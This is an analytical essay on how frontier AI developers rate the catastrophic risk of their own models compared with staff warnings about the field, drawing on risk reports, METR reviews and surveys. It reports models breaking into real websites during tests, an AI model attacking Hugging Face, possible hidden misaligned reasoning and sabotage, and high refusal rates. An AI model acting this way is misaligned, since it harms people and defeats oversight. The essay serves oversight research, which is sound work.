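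Samuel Marks, who leads a research team on overseeing AI at Anthropic, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come within a few years, and that more senior employees are more concerned. The claim about senior employees is his own impression, and he gave no figure. In September 2025, Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. That phrase covers more than extinction and has no deadline, so his 25% and Hubinger's 10% may not reflect a disagreement.

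Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. VandeHei and Allen reported that, days before Coxon resigned, Altman and other OpenAI leaders described AI as speeding into a frightening phase that people might not control. None of these statements includes a probability. Hundreds of OpenAI's staff also signed the pacing letter of July 2026.

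Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 statement too. In a July 2025 podcast interview he declined to give a figure for the risk but called it non-zero and probably non-negligible. In 2011 his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of human extinction from human-level AI at maybe 5%, maybe 50%. In an April 2025 paper, Google DeepMind's safety researchers called the permanent destruction of humanity a clear example of the severe harm they want to prevent, but they gave no probability.

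Meta's leaders have been the least alarmed. In October 2024 Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, told the Wall Street Journal that talk of an existential threat from AI was "complete B.S." In July 2025 chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about which models it released openly. LeCun has since left, and the chief scientist of Meta AI signed the pacing letter, so the company's scientific leadership now sounds much closer to its rivals'.

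Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said in March 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%. He gave no time frame either. When he launched Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Of these people, only Hubinger gave a probability for a defined harm within a defined period.

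Surveys of researchers cover more of the field, but they are older. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Among those who estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

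AI Impacts asked other respondents a narrower question, about the same outcomes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. This is inconsistent, because a disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause. The 2022 survey had the same inconsistency, with medians of 5% for the broader question and 10% for the narrower one, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Mentioning loss of control seems to have doubled the typical answer, so the difference between one person's 5% and another's 10% doesn't mean much.

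The two questions also set no time limit. When AI Impacts limited the period to 100 years, the median was still 5%. Hubinger is therefore much more pessimistic than the typical researcher, since he expects at least twice the risk in a tenth of the time and counts only outcomes in which everyone dies. These surveys covered the field, not the respondents' own research or employers, so they can't show whether researchers consider their own work less risky than the field's.

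### How Anthropic rates its own models

Anthropic has gone further than its rivals in rating the danger from its own models. In its first such assessment, a pilot in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) looked at models the company had deployed by that summer. They concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the models taking misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Hubinger, who later gave the alarming figure for the field, co-wrote the internal review of this reassuring report.

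The first full edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covered the company's activities as a whole, including models it used only internally. It defined catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harm from advanced AI, such as an existential threat or the fundamental destabilization of global systems. That is a far higher bar than the one in California's law, which begins at 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic gave four ratings:

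| Danger | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models inside powerful organizations | Very low but not negligible |
| AI that automates research and speeds it up dangerously | Very low |
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

None of the ratings is numerical. Anthropic concluded from them that the benefits to society of its AI development so far had outweighed the downsides, because that development kept the company in a position to do beneficial things.

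In April, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from a stronger model, Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for previous models. The next edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August and covering models up to 15 July, raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic said it raised the risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It added that its own arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeated the new rating and the reason for it. By then, Anthropic also rated the risk from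 automated AI research "low", up from very low in February.

The incidents included some at OpenAI. Anthropic's confidence fell partly because an OpenAI model attacked the AI company Hugging Face, as an outside reader notes in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Anthropic treated its rival's accident as evidence about its own models, which a company convinced that it was the exception could have dismissed as irrelevant.

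Anthropic had an instance of its own model, Claude, review the draft with access to internal messages and documents. According to The Next Web, Claude described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Claude also criticized one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but it didn't revise the sections first.

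### What "low" is made of

In the August report, Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned behaviour that nothing stops. It divides the behaviour it considers most relevant into misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each type, it multiplies

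chance that it exists × harm expected if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop

Anthropic thinks there is a high chance that known kinds of misalignment exist, because it has seen them. It expects them to cause little harm and thinks safeguards would catch most of that harm. It considers unknown, widespread misalignment very unlikely, but only "somewhat likely" to be stopped if it did exist.

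The probabilities in Anthropic's argument are in words, so readers can accept every sentence of it and still reach very different estimates of the risk. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1%, assumes that safeguards fail 30% of the time, and gives unstopped misalignment a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe. That reader puts the risk at 0.03%. Another, using 5%, 45% and 50%, gets about 1.1%, almost forty times as much.

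Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models probably can't hide misaligned reasoning or actions from the company. If that is true, finding no sign of severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none. But several of the other claims also fail if this one is wrong. Anthropic acknowledges both points in the report.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi agrees with Anthropic's overall risk rating of "low" but finds several of the arguments for it weak. He reasons that if widespread misalignment existed without the company knowing, it would already have got past the checks meant to limit the harm. He also points out that Anthropic separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so on his reading the overall rating could never have been "very low".

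Anthropic also corrected an old rating after discovering that for eleven months its filters against bioweapons had not covered the platforms where contractors tested its models. The Next Web reports that the company found no clearly concerning misuse, but now rates the weapons risk its models posed in February as low instead of very low. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist. The February report was wrong because nobody had thought of those platforms as a source of risk, and overlooking such sources is the usual weakness of the inside view.

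### Two ways to compare a company with its industry

Anthropic assesses each danger in two ways. Marginal risk is the risk that Anthropic's systems add to the risk other developers' systems already pose. Industry-wide risk, which Anthropic also calls absolute risk, is the risk that would exist if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

The industry-wide assessment assumes that rivals behave as Anthropic does. This is useful because a company can't lower its rating by arguing that rivals are just as dangerous, but it also means the rating doesn't forecast the industry's actual risk. If Anthropic's models carried a 0.1% risk and a careless rival's carried 5%, the industry-wide rating would still be low. An executive could sign a report with that rating and believe that the industry's actual risk was serious.

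Anthropic's scaling policy, the rules under which it publishes these reports, openly allows for that combination. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company can use a report to signal that the industry's risk is unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. If it proceeds partly because its marginal risk is small, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

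The reports also contain little about the future, whereas Hubinger's 10% figure covers ten years. The February edition contains one conditional forecast. If AI models routinely did important technical work with very little human oversight, as senior technical staff do, Anthropic would regard sabotage with very severe consequences as "highly plausible". Companies are trying to build models that can work this way. thezvi would like the reports to include projections for future models. Outsiders would need these to compare Anthropic's view of itself with its employees' view of the field.

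### What the other developers publish

The other large US developers have mostly described the conditions under which a model would become too dangerous, instead of estimating how dangerous their models are.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework sorts models by whether they have reached "High" or "Critical" capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It aims to prevent the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI acted on these categories in August 2026, when it slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

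Google DeepMind similarly checks whether a model has reached one of its "critical capability levels", at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta assesses whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The word "uniquely" makes this a threshold for marginal risk. xAI's 2025 framework sets limits on test scores, including a requirement that a model lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure.

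None of these frameworks produces an overall estimate of the risk from the company's models. In August 2026 The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own safeguards. The lack of ratings doesn't mean that the companies think their models are safe. It would also be unfair to conclude, simply because Anthropic publishes its views on both the risk to society and the risk from its own models, that it sees a wider gap between them than its rivals do.

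| Developer | Judgment about the field | Harm and deadline | Judgment about its own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hubinger, 2026: above 10% | AI kills all humans, within a decade | August 2026: "low" misalignment risk, for models up to 15 July |
| OpenAI | Altman, 2023: a global priority | Extinction, no deadline | Capability thresholds by type of danger |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis, 2025: non-zero, probably non-negligible | Existential catastrophe, no deadline | Capability thresholds by type of danger |
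| Meta | Zuckerberg, 2025: new safety concerns | Not defined | Whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe |
| xAI | Musk, 2024: 10% or 20% | End of humanity, no deadline | Limits on test scores |

### What outside reviewers found

In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published a review of the February report's section on automated research. METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the report that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low.

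METR agreed with the rating mostly because of evidence outside the report. Its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that it had done so. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

Most of the criticism in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concerns a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, which the company used as its main evidence. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have answered "unlikely" and the result would have looked reassuring. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%.

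Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the eleven who had given the reassuring answer. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that anyone had pressed the employees to change their minds, but it warned that people may feel more pressure to give a low answer in a conversation than in a survey.

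METR also suspected that the wording could encourage low answers, since the survey asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see". It questioned Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because its model couldn't fully automate research. METR argued that AI could still speed up progress enormously if it ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR again accepted the rating in its November review of the August edition, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

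The threshold concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told different readers. In the public report, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases are accurate, but "less than two" makes it sound as if there is a margin of safety.

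Anthropic had some control over what METR's reviewers could publish. It could have vetoed the May review, though it neither did so nor redacted anything. The same was true of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a later and lighter review of the August misalignment section based only on the internal version of the report. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), the evaluators had much deeper access and could freely state their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

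That reason may well be sincere, and a reader worried about a race should give it some weight. But outsiders still have to trust METR's judgment without seeing the evidence. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an external review of the Risk Reports, but thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August edition.

### What developers say about their rivals

Developers' employees often criticize competitors more harshly than their own company, and some explain their own work by pointing to those competitors. Nolan reports that Coxon, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that neither was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the danger well but keep building because they believe that no rival will be as responsible and that their company therefore has the best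 chance of working out how to build very powerful AI safely. He called this being "locked in a race to get there first".

Marks gave a similar explanation from inside the company, writing that developers carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The year before, he had criticized one such competitor, xAI, for launching Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety tests. He called the launch "reckless", and Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also condemned it. thezvi recalls Musk saying that xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety.

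Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each company thus has a stated reason for its conduct that depends on another developer being careless.

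Tests are better evidence than comparisons by people who have moved from one company to another, because those people have chosen a side. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety evaluations on each other's public models and published the results that August. Anthropic found that o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted. In a test of how often models make up answers, Claude models refused up to 70% of questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes.

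OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models gave neither company much reason to regard the other as the reckless one, since OpenAI's models differed from each other at least as much as they differed from Anthropic's. However, the tests covered behaviour, not security or the speed of development. The models are now several generations old, and neither company tested xAI's or Meta's.

The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the survey of security experts mentioned earlier, asks independent experts to grade AI developers in its AI Safety Index. In the summer of 2025 they gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and both xAI and Meta a D. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe, either in that edition or in the next one that December. The ranking supports Anthropic's claim to be more careful than its rivals, but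 that is weak reassurance if none of these companies has a credible plan to prevent such a catastrophe.

### What the largest companies disclose

Frontier developers are unusual in talking about catastrophe at all. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked at what large companies of every kind publicly acknowledge about AI. They sampled the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and checked each one for the 24 risks that experts had rated in the group's earlier Delphi study. An AI model did the first round of coding, and people checked every result. The researchers emailed the companies to ask for corrections, but only 16 replied.

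About a third of the 100 largest companies (32%) acknowledged no AI risk, as did an estimated 62% (±8 points) of the 1,000 largest. Any public statement that a risk exists or is relevant counted as an acknowledgement, whether or not the company described a response.

| Risk | Acknowledged by the 100 largest | Estimate for the 1,000 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
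| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 10.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% |
| AI misalignment | 2% | 0.2% |
| Competitive racing | 0% | 0.9% |
| Concentration of power | 0% | 0% |

The risks that experts considered most severe were no more likely to appear in company documents than the others. Among the five most severe, weapons and cyberattacks were the only ones companies often acknowledged. No company in the top 100 acknowledged competitive racing, and the 0.9% estimate for the top 1,000 comes from a single company in the random sample.

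Companies in the top 100 were about 7.4 percentage points more likely to acknowledge a risk for each extra point of vulnerability on the experts' five-point scale. But companies whose role made them more responsible for dealing with a risk were no more likely to acknowledge it. This fits the distinction between risk to the organization and risk from it. According to earlier research cited by Saeri and colleagues, companies left to choose which risks to report will include those to their own finances and neglect those that fall on the public.

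Thirteen of the 100 largest companies, including Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, develop general-purpose models. They acknowledged an average of 8.1 risks, compared with 2.9 across all 100 companies. Eleven of the thirteen (85%) acknowledged discrimination, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment, and no other company in the top 100 did. Many Google and Meta employees signed the pacing letter a few months after the researchers collected the documents, so a company's official documents can omit a danger that worries many of its staff.

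The study excluded OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff have been the most outspoken, because neither was publicly listed when the researchers chose the sample. It also measured what companies disclose, not what they believe or do, and disclosures can understate or overstate how well a company manages a risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some kind of safeguard, but they rarely linked it to a particular risk. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say it did not influence the results.

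### Liability, share sales and lobbying

Companies have legal reasons to choose their words carefully. A developer that publishes a high estimate of the harm its model might do gives future plaintiffs evidence that it knew of the danger. California's law on frontier AI forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That should discourage a company from calling a dangerous model safe, but it also encourages vague language, because it is hard to prove that a risk rating of "low" was false. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, but those reports are not public.

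A company selling shares has a reason to disclose risks, because investors can sue if its prospectus omits an important one, while mentioning a risk that never materializes does it little harm. In November 2026 Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The company's policy sets that threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of capability improvement before AI contributed much to the work. In August it had told the public that the speed-up hadn't reached a factor of 2. The wording for investors was more worrying, but the filing came almost three months later, and the speed-up may have grown in between. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks the company had already crossed the threshold.

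Critics suspect that developers warn about extinction to make their technology seem powerful. According to VandeHei and Allen, they accuse the two companies of exaggerating to raise their valuations and attract rules that would benefit only the dominant developers. Nolan notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares when the September warnings appeared. Hype could explain a vague warning about how powerful AI is becoming, but it is a poor explanation for Hubinger's admission that his employer has no plan for aligning superintelligence, which is unlikely to attract investors.

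Coxon thought the bias ran the other way. He wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. He had just left the company, so he had less reason than most to protect it, but outsiders can't check private conversations. If he is right, the leaders' public estimates for the field are lower than their private ones, and the gap between their private estimates and their companies' ratings is wider than it appears.

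Developers' statements about regulation can also be lobbying, so it is hard to infer from them how developers see risk. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. He may have changed his mind about the danger or about China, or he may have adapted his position to suit the new administration.

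A company's position on a particular bill is more revealing, because the bill would impose obligations on it. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and made them liable for some catastrophic harms. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk supported it, although it would have covered xAI too. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. A company that took the danger seriously could sincerely hold that view. The governor vetoed the bill that September, so none of the companies had to comply with it.

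## What each explanation predicts about AI developers

An AI developer might rate its own models as low-risk while its staff fear for humanity because the rating is accurate, or because the company is biased, badly organized, waiting for somebody else to act, or stuck in a race. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the company's estimates, spending and lobbying. The table lists these predictions in testable form and scores them against the evidence so far.

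| Explanation | Prediction | It fails if | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate difference | Developers' estimates for their own models add up to their estimate for the field | The total is far too low and nobody can name an outside source for the rest | Not measured |
| Accurate difference | Outside reviewers agree with the estimates | Reviewers with full access give higher ones | Mostly fits, for one developer |
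| Optimism bias | A developer rates its own model safer than outsiders do on the same evidence | Outsiders are equally reassured | Fits in one clear case |
| Optimism bias | The gap is wider against vague rivals and narrower where companies share information | Neither makes a difference | A hint in favour |
| Organizational production | Estimates fall near launch dates | They hold steady or rise | Conflicts, weakly |
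| Organizational production | Estimates rise after incidents that outsiders could have foreseen | They rise beforehand, or nobody could have foreseen the incidents | Partly fits |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Estimates stay high while safety spending and ownership of the problem thin out as developers multiply | Spending and ownership hold up | Hardly measured |
| Collective-action framing | Developers admit a high risk, continue, and back binding rules | They oppose rules that would bind their rivals too | Fits Anthropic best |

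### Estimates that nobody can add up

The coherence test needs a numerical risk estimate from every developer for the same harm over the same period, and no developer provides one. Most report capability thresholds instead of an overall risk. For example, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first Google DeepMind model to trigger an early warning for chemical and biological risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The company added safeguards in response, so someone there judged the danger to be real. But neither that early warning nor Anthropic's "low" is a number, so they can't be added together.

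Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with Anthropic's ratings, but the clearest case supports two explanations. METR accepted the February rating for automated research, as we would expect if the estimate was accurate. But METR relied mostly on evidence from outside the report, and Anthropic's staff found the company's own evidence more reassuring than METR did, as optimism bias predicts.

Which reading is correct depends on what Anthropic's staff knew but didn't write down. They used the model every day and may have had good reasons for confidence that the report left out, in which case the estimate was sound but poorly explained. If the staff survey was their main reason, they were right without having good grounds for it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the first review, so outside checking may shrink the difference between insiders and outsiders before anyone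 can measure it.

thezvi was more critical of Anthropic's August misalignment rating, and would be inclined to call the risk "medium" rather than "low". He adds that nobody has strictly defined these words, so a one-step difference is weak evidence of bias.

Other developers give outsiders less to agree or disagree with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on whether independent experts validate their accounts of how a model could cause a catastrophe. One developer got 25% because it consulted outside experts while drafting these accounts but didn't have them review the final versions.

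### Vague rivals and senior staff

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model "shows more aligned behavior than models from other developers", without naming any in that summary. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models. This fits optimism bias, which predicts that a company will rate itself more favourably against unnamed rivals than against named ones. But the comparisons cover different generations of models, and Anthropic's may have overtaken its rivals' in between. A proper test would ask the same people to compare the same models, once with those of "other developers" and once with those of each rival by name.

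In the psychological studies, the belief most closely tied to optimism is a strong sense of control, which is easy to find among AI developers. In his November essay, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" and argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies do. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei is surely right that safeguards change the risk, but Anthropic may have less control than he thinks, since its bioweapon filters missed the contractors' platforms for eleven months.

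If a sense of control made leaders complacent, the most senior people should worry least, but Marks reports that concern generally rises with seniority. At NASA, managers' estimates of the risk of failure were a thousand times lower than working engineers' estimates, so if Marks is right, AI developers differ from NASA in this respect.

Marks's impression doesn't rule out the optimism explanation, because he is describing fear of AI as a whole, and a person can have that fear and still be very confident in their own company. Senior staff may also see more of the unreleased models, or they may have joined early because they already worried about AI. To learn whether they are also more pessimistic about their own company's models, someone would have to ask staff of every rank to estimate the risk from those models and from AI as a whole.

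### Launches, incidents and the word "low"

Anthropic has now rated the danger from misaligned models often enough for a rough check on timing.

| Date | Occasion | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report | Very low, not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Risk Report | Very low, not negligible |
| April 2026 | Update for Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
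| June 2026 | System card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as corrected | Very low |
| 24 July 2026 | Launch of Claude Opus 5 | Repeats "very low" for Fable 5 and finds nothing newly concerning |
| 14 August 2026 | Risk Report | Low |
| Late August 2026 | System card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

No rating fell near a launch, and Anthropic kept the higher rating at a launch two weeks after adopting it. This conflicts with the idea that deadlines push estimates down. However, the only change in the rating's wording came in a periodic report, three weeks after Anthropic had launched Opus 5 with the lower rating. That timing is more suspicious if the staff who wrote the launch document already knew about the incidents that led the company to change the rating.

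The scale is also too coarse to show much of the effect of pressure. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 originally rated the alignment risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in the body. On 25 June Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low", but seven weeks later the official rating was "low".

The rise in August counts against the view that the company simply manufactures reassurance, since Anthropic raised the rating even though it had an excuse to leave it alone. The rise also counts against optimism bias, because it was partly a response to an accident at a rival.

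The rating still changed only after incidents. According to thezvi, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real websites during tests only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records. The review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, according to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar. It is unclear whether outsiders could have foreseen them. In the letter, the congressman complains that Anthropic hasn't fully answered whether anybody inside or outside the company had warned of such an incident. If somebody had, the case would look much like the O-rings. The gap in the bioweapon filters fits the prediction better, since an auditor with a list of every platform that ran the models could have found it in an afternoon.

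### Who owns the problem

To test for diffusion of responsibility among frontier developers, researchers would need each company's safety budget and a record of who was responsible for catastrophic risk, over the years when the number of developers grew. The existing record covers a much more crowded field, the hundreds of thousands of models that people share on the Hugging Face website. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collected the model cards there, the pages on which developers describe their models.

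| | October 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | 32,111 | 461,181 |
| With a section on risks | 17.3% | 14% |
| With a risk section not copied from another card | 1.0% | 0.6% |

While the number of cards grew fourteenfold, the share of developers who wrote anything original about risk fell by about two-fifths. In 2024, 52,983 cards still had the website's default text asking for details of risks instead of the details themselves. This looks like diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible when they are part of a larger group.

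But a hobbyist who adapts somebody else's model has a decent reason to copy the original card, and many new hobbyists would lower the percentages even if serious developers had become more careful. Rao and colleagues also found that developers mostly report technical faults such as bias, while malicious use and misinformation make up the largest share of recorded incidents. They think developers underreport these risks because it is hard to predict what users will do. Developers might equally underreport them because they consider them the users' fault.

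Jacob Coxon's account of Anthropic suggests the opposite about people inside the frontier companies. People who think that only they will act responsibly have, if anything, too strong a sense of duty, and they have concluded that their duty is to build AI.

### Admitting the danger and carrying on

Developers that see a collective-action problem can be expected to admit the risk, continue development, and support binding rules. Anthropic does all three. In August it raised its risk rating and decided not to release its strongest model, Model 2, but it was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios. Its six-week training delay in November is a partial exception to continuing development. Amodei wrote in June that Anthropic had supported state transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that it was time for binding regulation, which he likens to aircraft testing. His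 November proposals include a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

The other developers fit this prediction less well. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's 2024 bill, which would have bound their rivals too, and OpenAI did not support shared limits until 2026. The prediction would be wrong about a company that kept objecting to every actual bill.

The staff letter of July 2026, which mentions "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, fits the framing almost word for word. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the letter is less independent of the companies than it looks. The letter also fits diffusion, since the signatories ask the US government to support an effort that would take years while they go on with their jobs. The two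 explanations predict different responses from the signatories if a deal were on offer.

In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the developers to agree immediately on a framework for pacing their work. If the companies' problem is that none of them can slow down alone, as they argue, they could start by talking to each other. They could reply that competition law may restrict such an agreement or, more convincingly, that nothing would enforce it. But neither problem stops them from publishing the terms they would accept.

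Marks gives two reasons for carrying on, the fear of less responsible rivals and commercial pressure. An agreement would remove the first, but it would remove the second only if the companies would be better off slowing down together. A company that just wants the revenue may not be better off.

### Low now, above 10% in a decade

Evan Hubinger reconciled his two judgments in a post quoted in Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He wrote that he is worried about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build more and more capable successors, rather than about present models. The two judgments are consistent if future models are much more dangerous than present ones, and it is possible to work out how much more dangerous they would have to be.

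If the 10% combined risk from the five independent developers in the earlier example is the chance of extinction within a decade, each developer's equal share is about 2.1%. If one company is four times as safe as each of its rivals, its models carry a risk of about 0.6%. "Low" has no number attached, so the table uses three possible values.

| Risk from the company's present models | Risk its future models must add, equal share | Risk its future models must add, four times as safe as rivals |
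|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | About 70 times as much | About 20 times as much |
| 0.1% | About 20 times as much | About 5 times as much |
| 1% | About as much again | Impossible |

The last cell is impossible because the risk from the present models alone would exceed the company's whole share. These multiples are minimums because Anthropic's rating also covers catastrophes short of extinction, so the present risk of extinction may be smaller than the rating implies.

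A twentyfold or seventyfold rise isn't far-fetched by Anthropic's own account. In the August report, as thezvi quotes it, the company describes the most acute form of automated AI research as an effective scale-up of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. It also lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities could change suddenly with scale. If so, "low" describes models that will be obsolete in months, and readers who are reassured by it are drawing a conclusion that Hubinger doesn't.

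His two statements can both be true even if Anthropic is no safer than other developers. Only the further claim that most of the danger over the decade will come from other companies assumes that it is safer. That claim is harder to defend for a company that intends to stay in the lead. Suppose any disaster would come from whichever developer first builds AI that improves itself, and Anthropic has a 40% chance of being first. If every developer were equally dangerous, Anthropic would account for 4 of the 10 percentage points. To account for only 2, it would need a 5% chance of disaster if it were first, against 13.3% for the others, so it would have to be more than two and a half times as safe. Anthropic's slightly better grade in the AI Safety Index is some evidence of a difference, but not nearly enough to show one that large.

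Marginal risk also matters to the decision to keep building. A company that carries a 2.1% risk over the decade adds only about 0.2 percentage points to the world's risk if rivals would recreate nine-tenths of the danger in its absence. If they would recreate half, it adds about one point, or roughly a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing everyone. Anyone who thinks the field's risk is above 10% and keeps building needs to believe either that rivals would recreate something like nine-tenths of the danger, or that the benefits and the influence over rivals justify adding about a point of risk.

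Bias could enter at each of these steps, but probably not equally. Outsiders have reviewed the rating of present models, and METR's review roughly upheld one part of it. The assumption about future models depends on the company's hope of solving alignment in time. That is a forecast about its own project, and people tend to make such forecasts badly when they take the inside view. Marks describes the plan, "insofar as there is a plan", as getting AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's systems. The assumptions about rivals are the least tested and the most flattering to the company.

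### Alarm as a strategy

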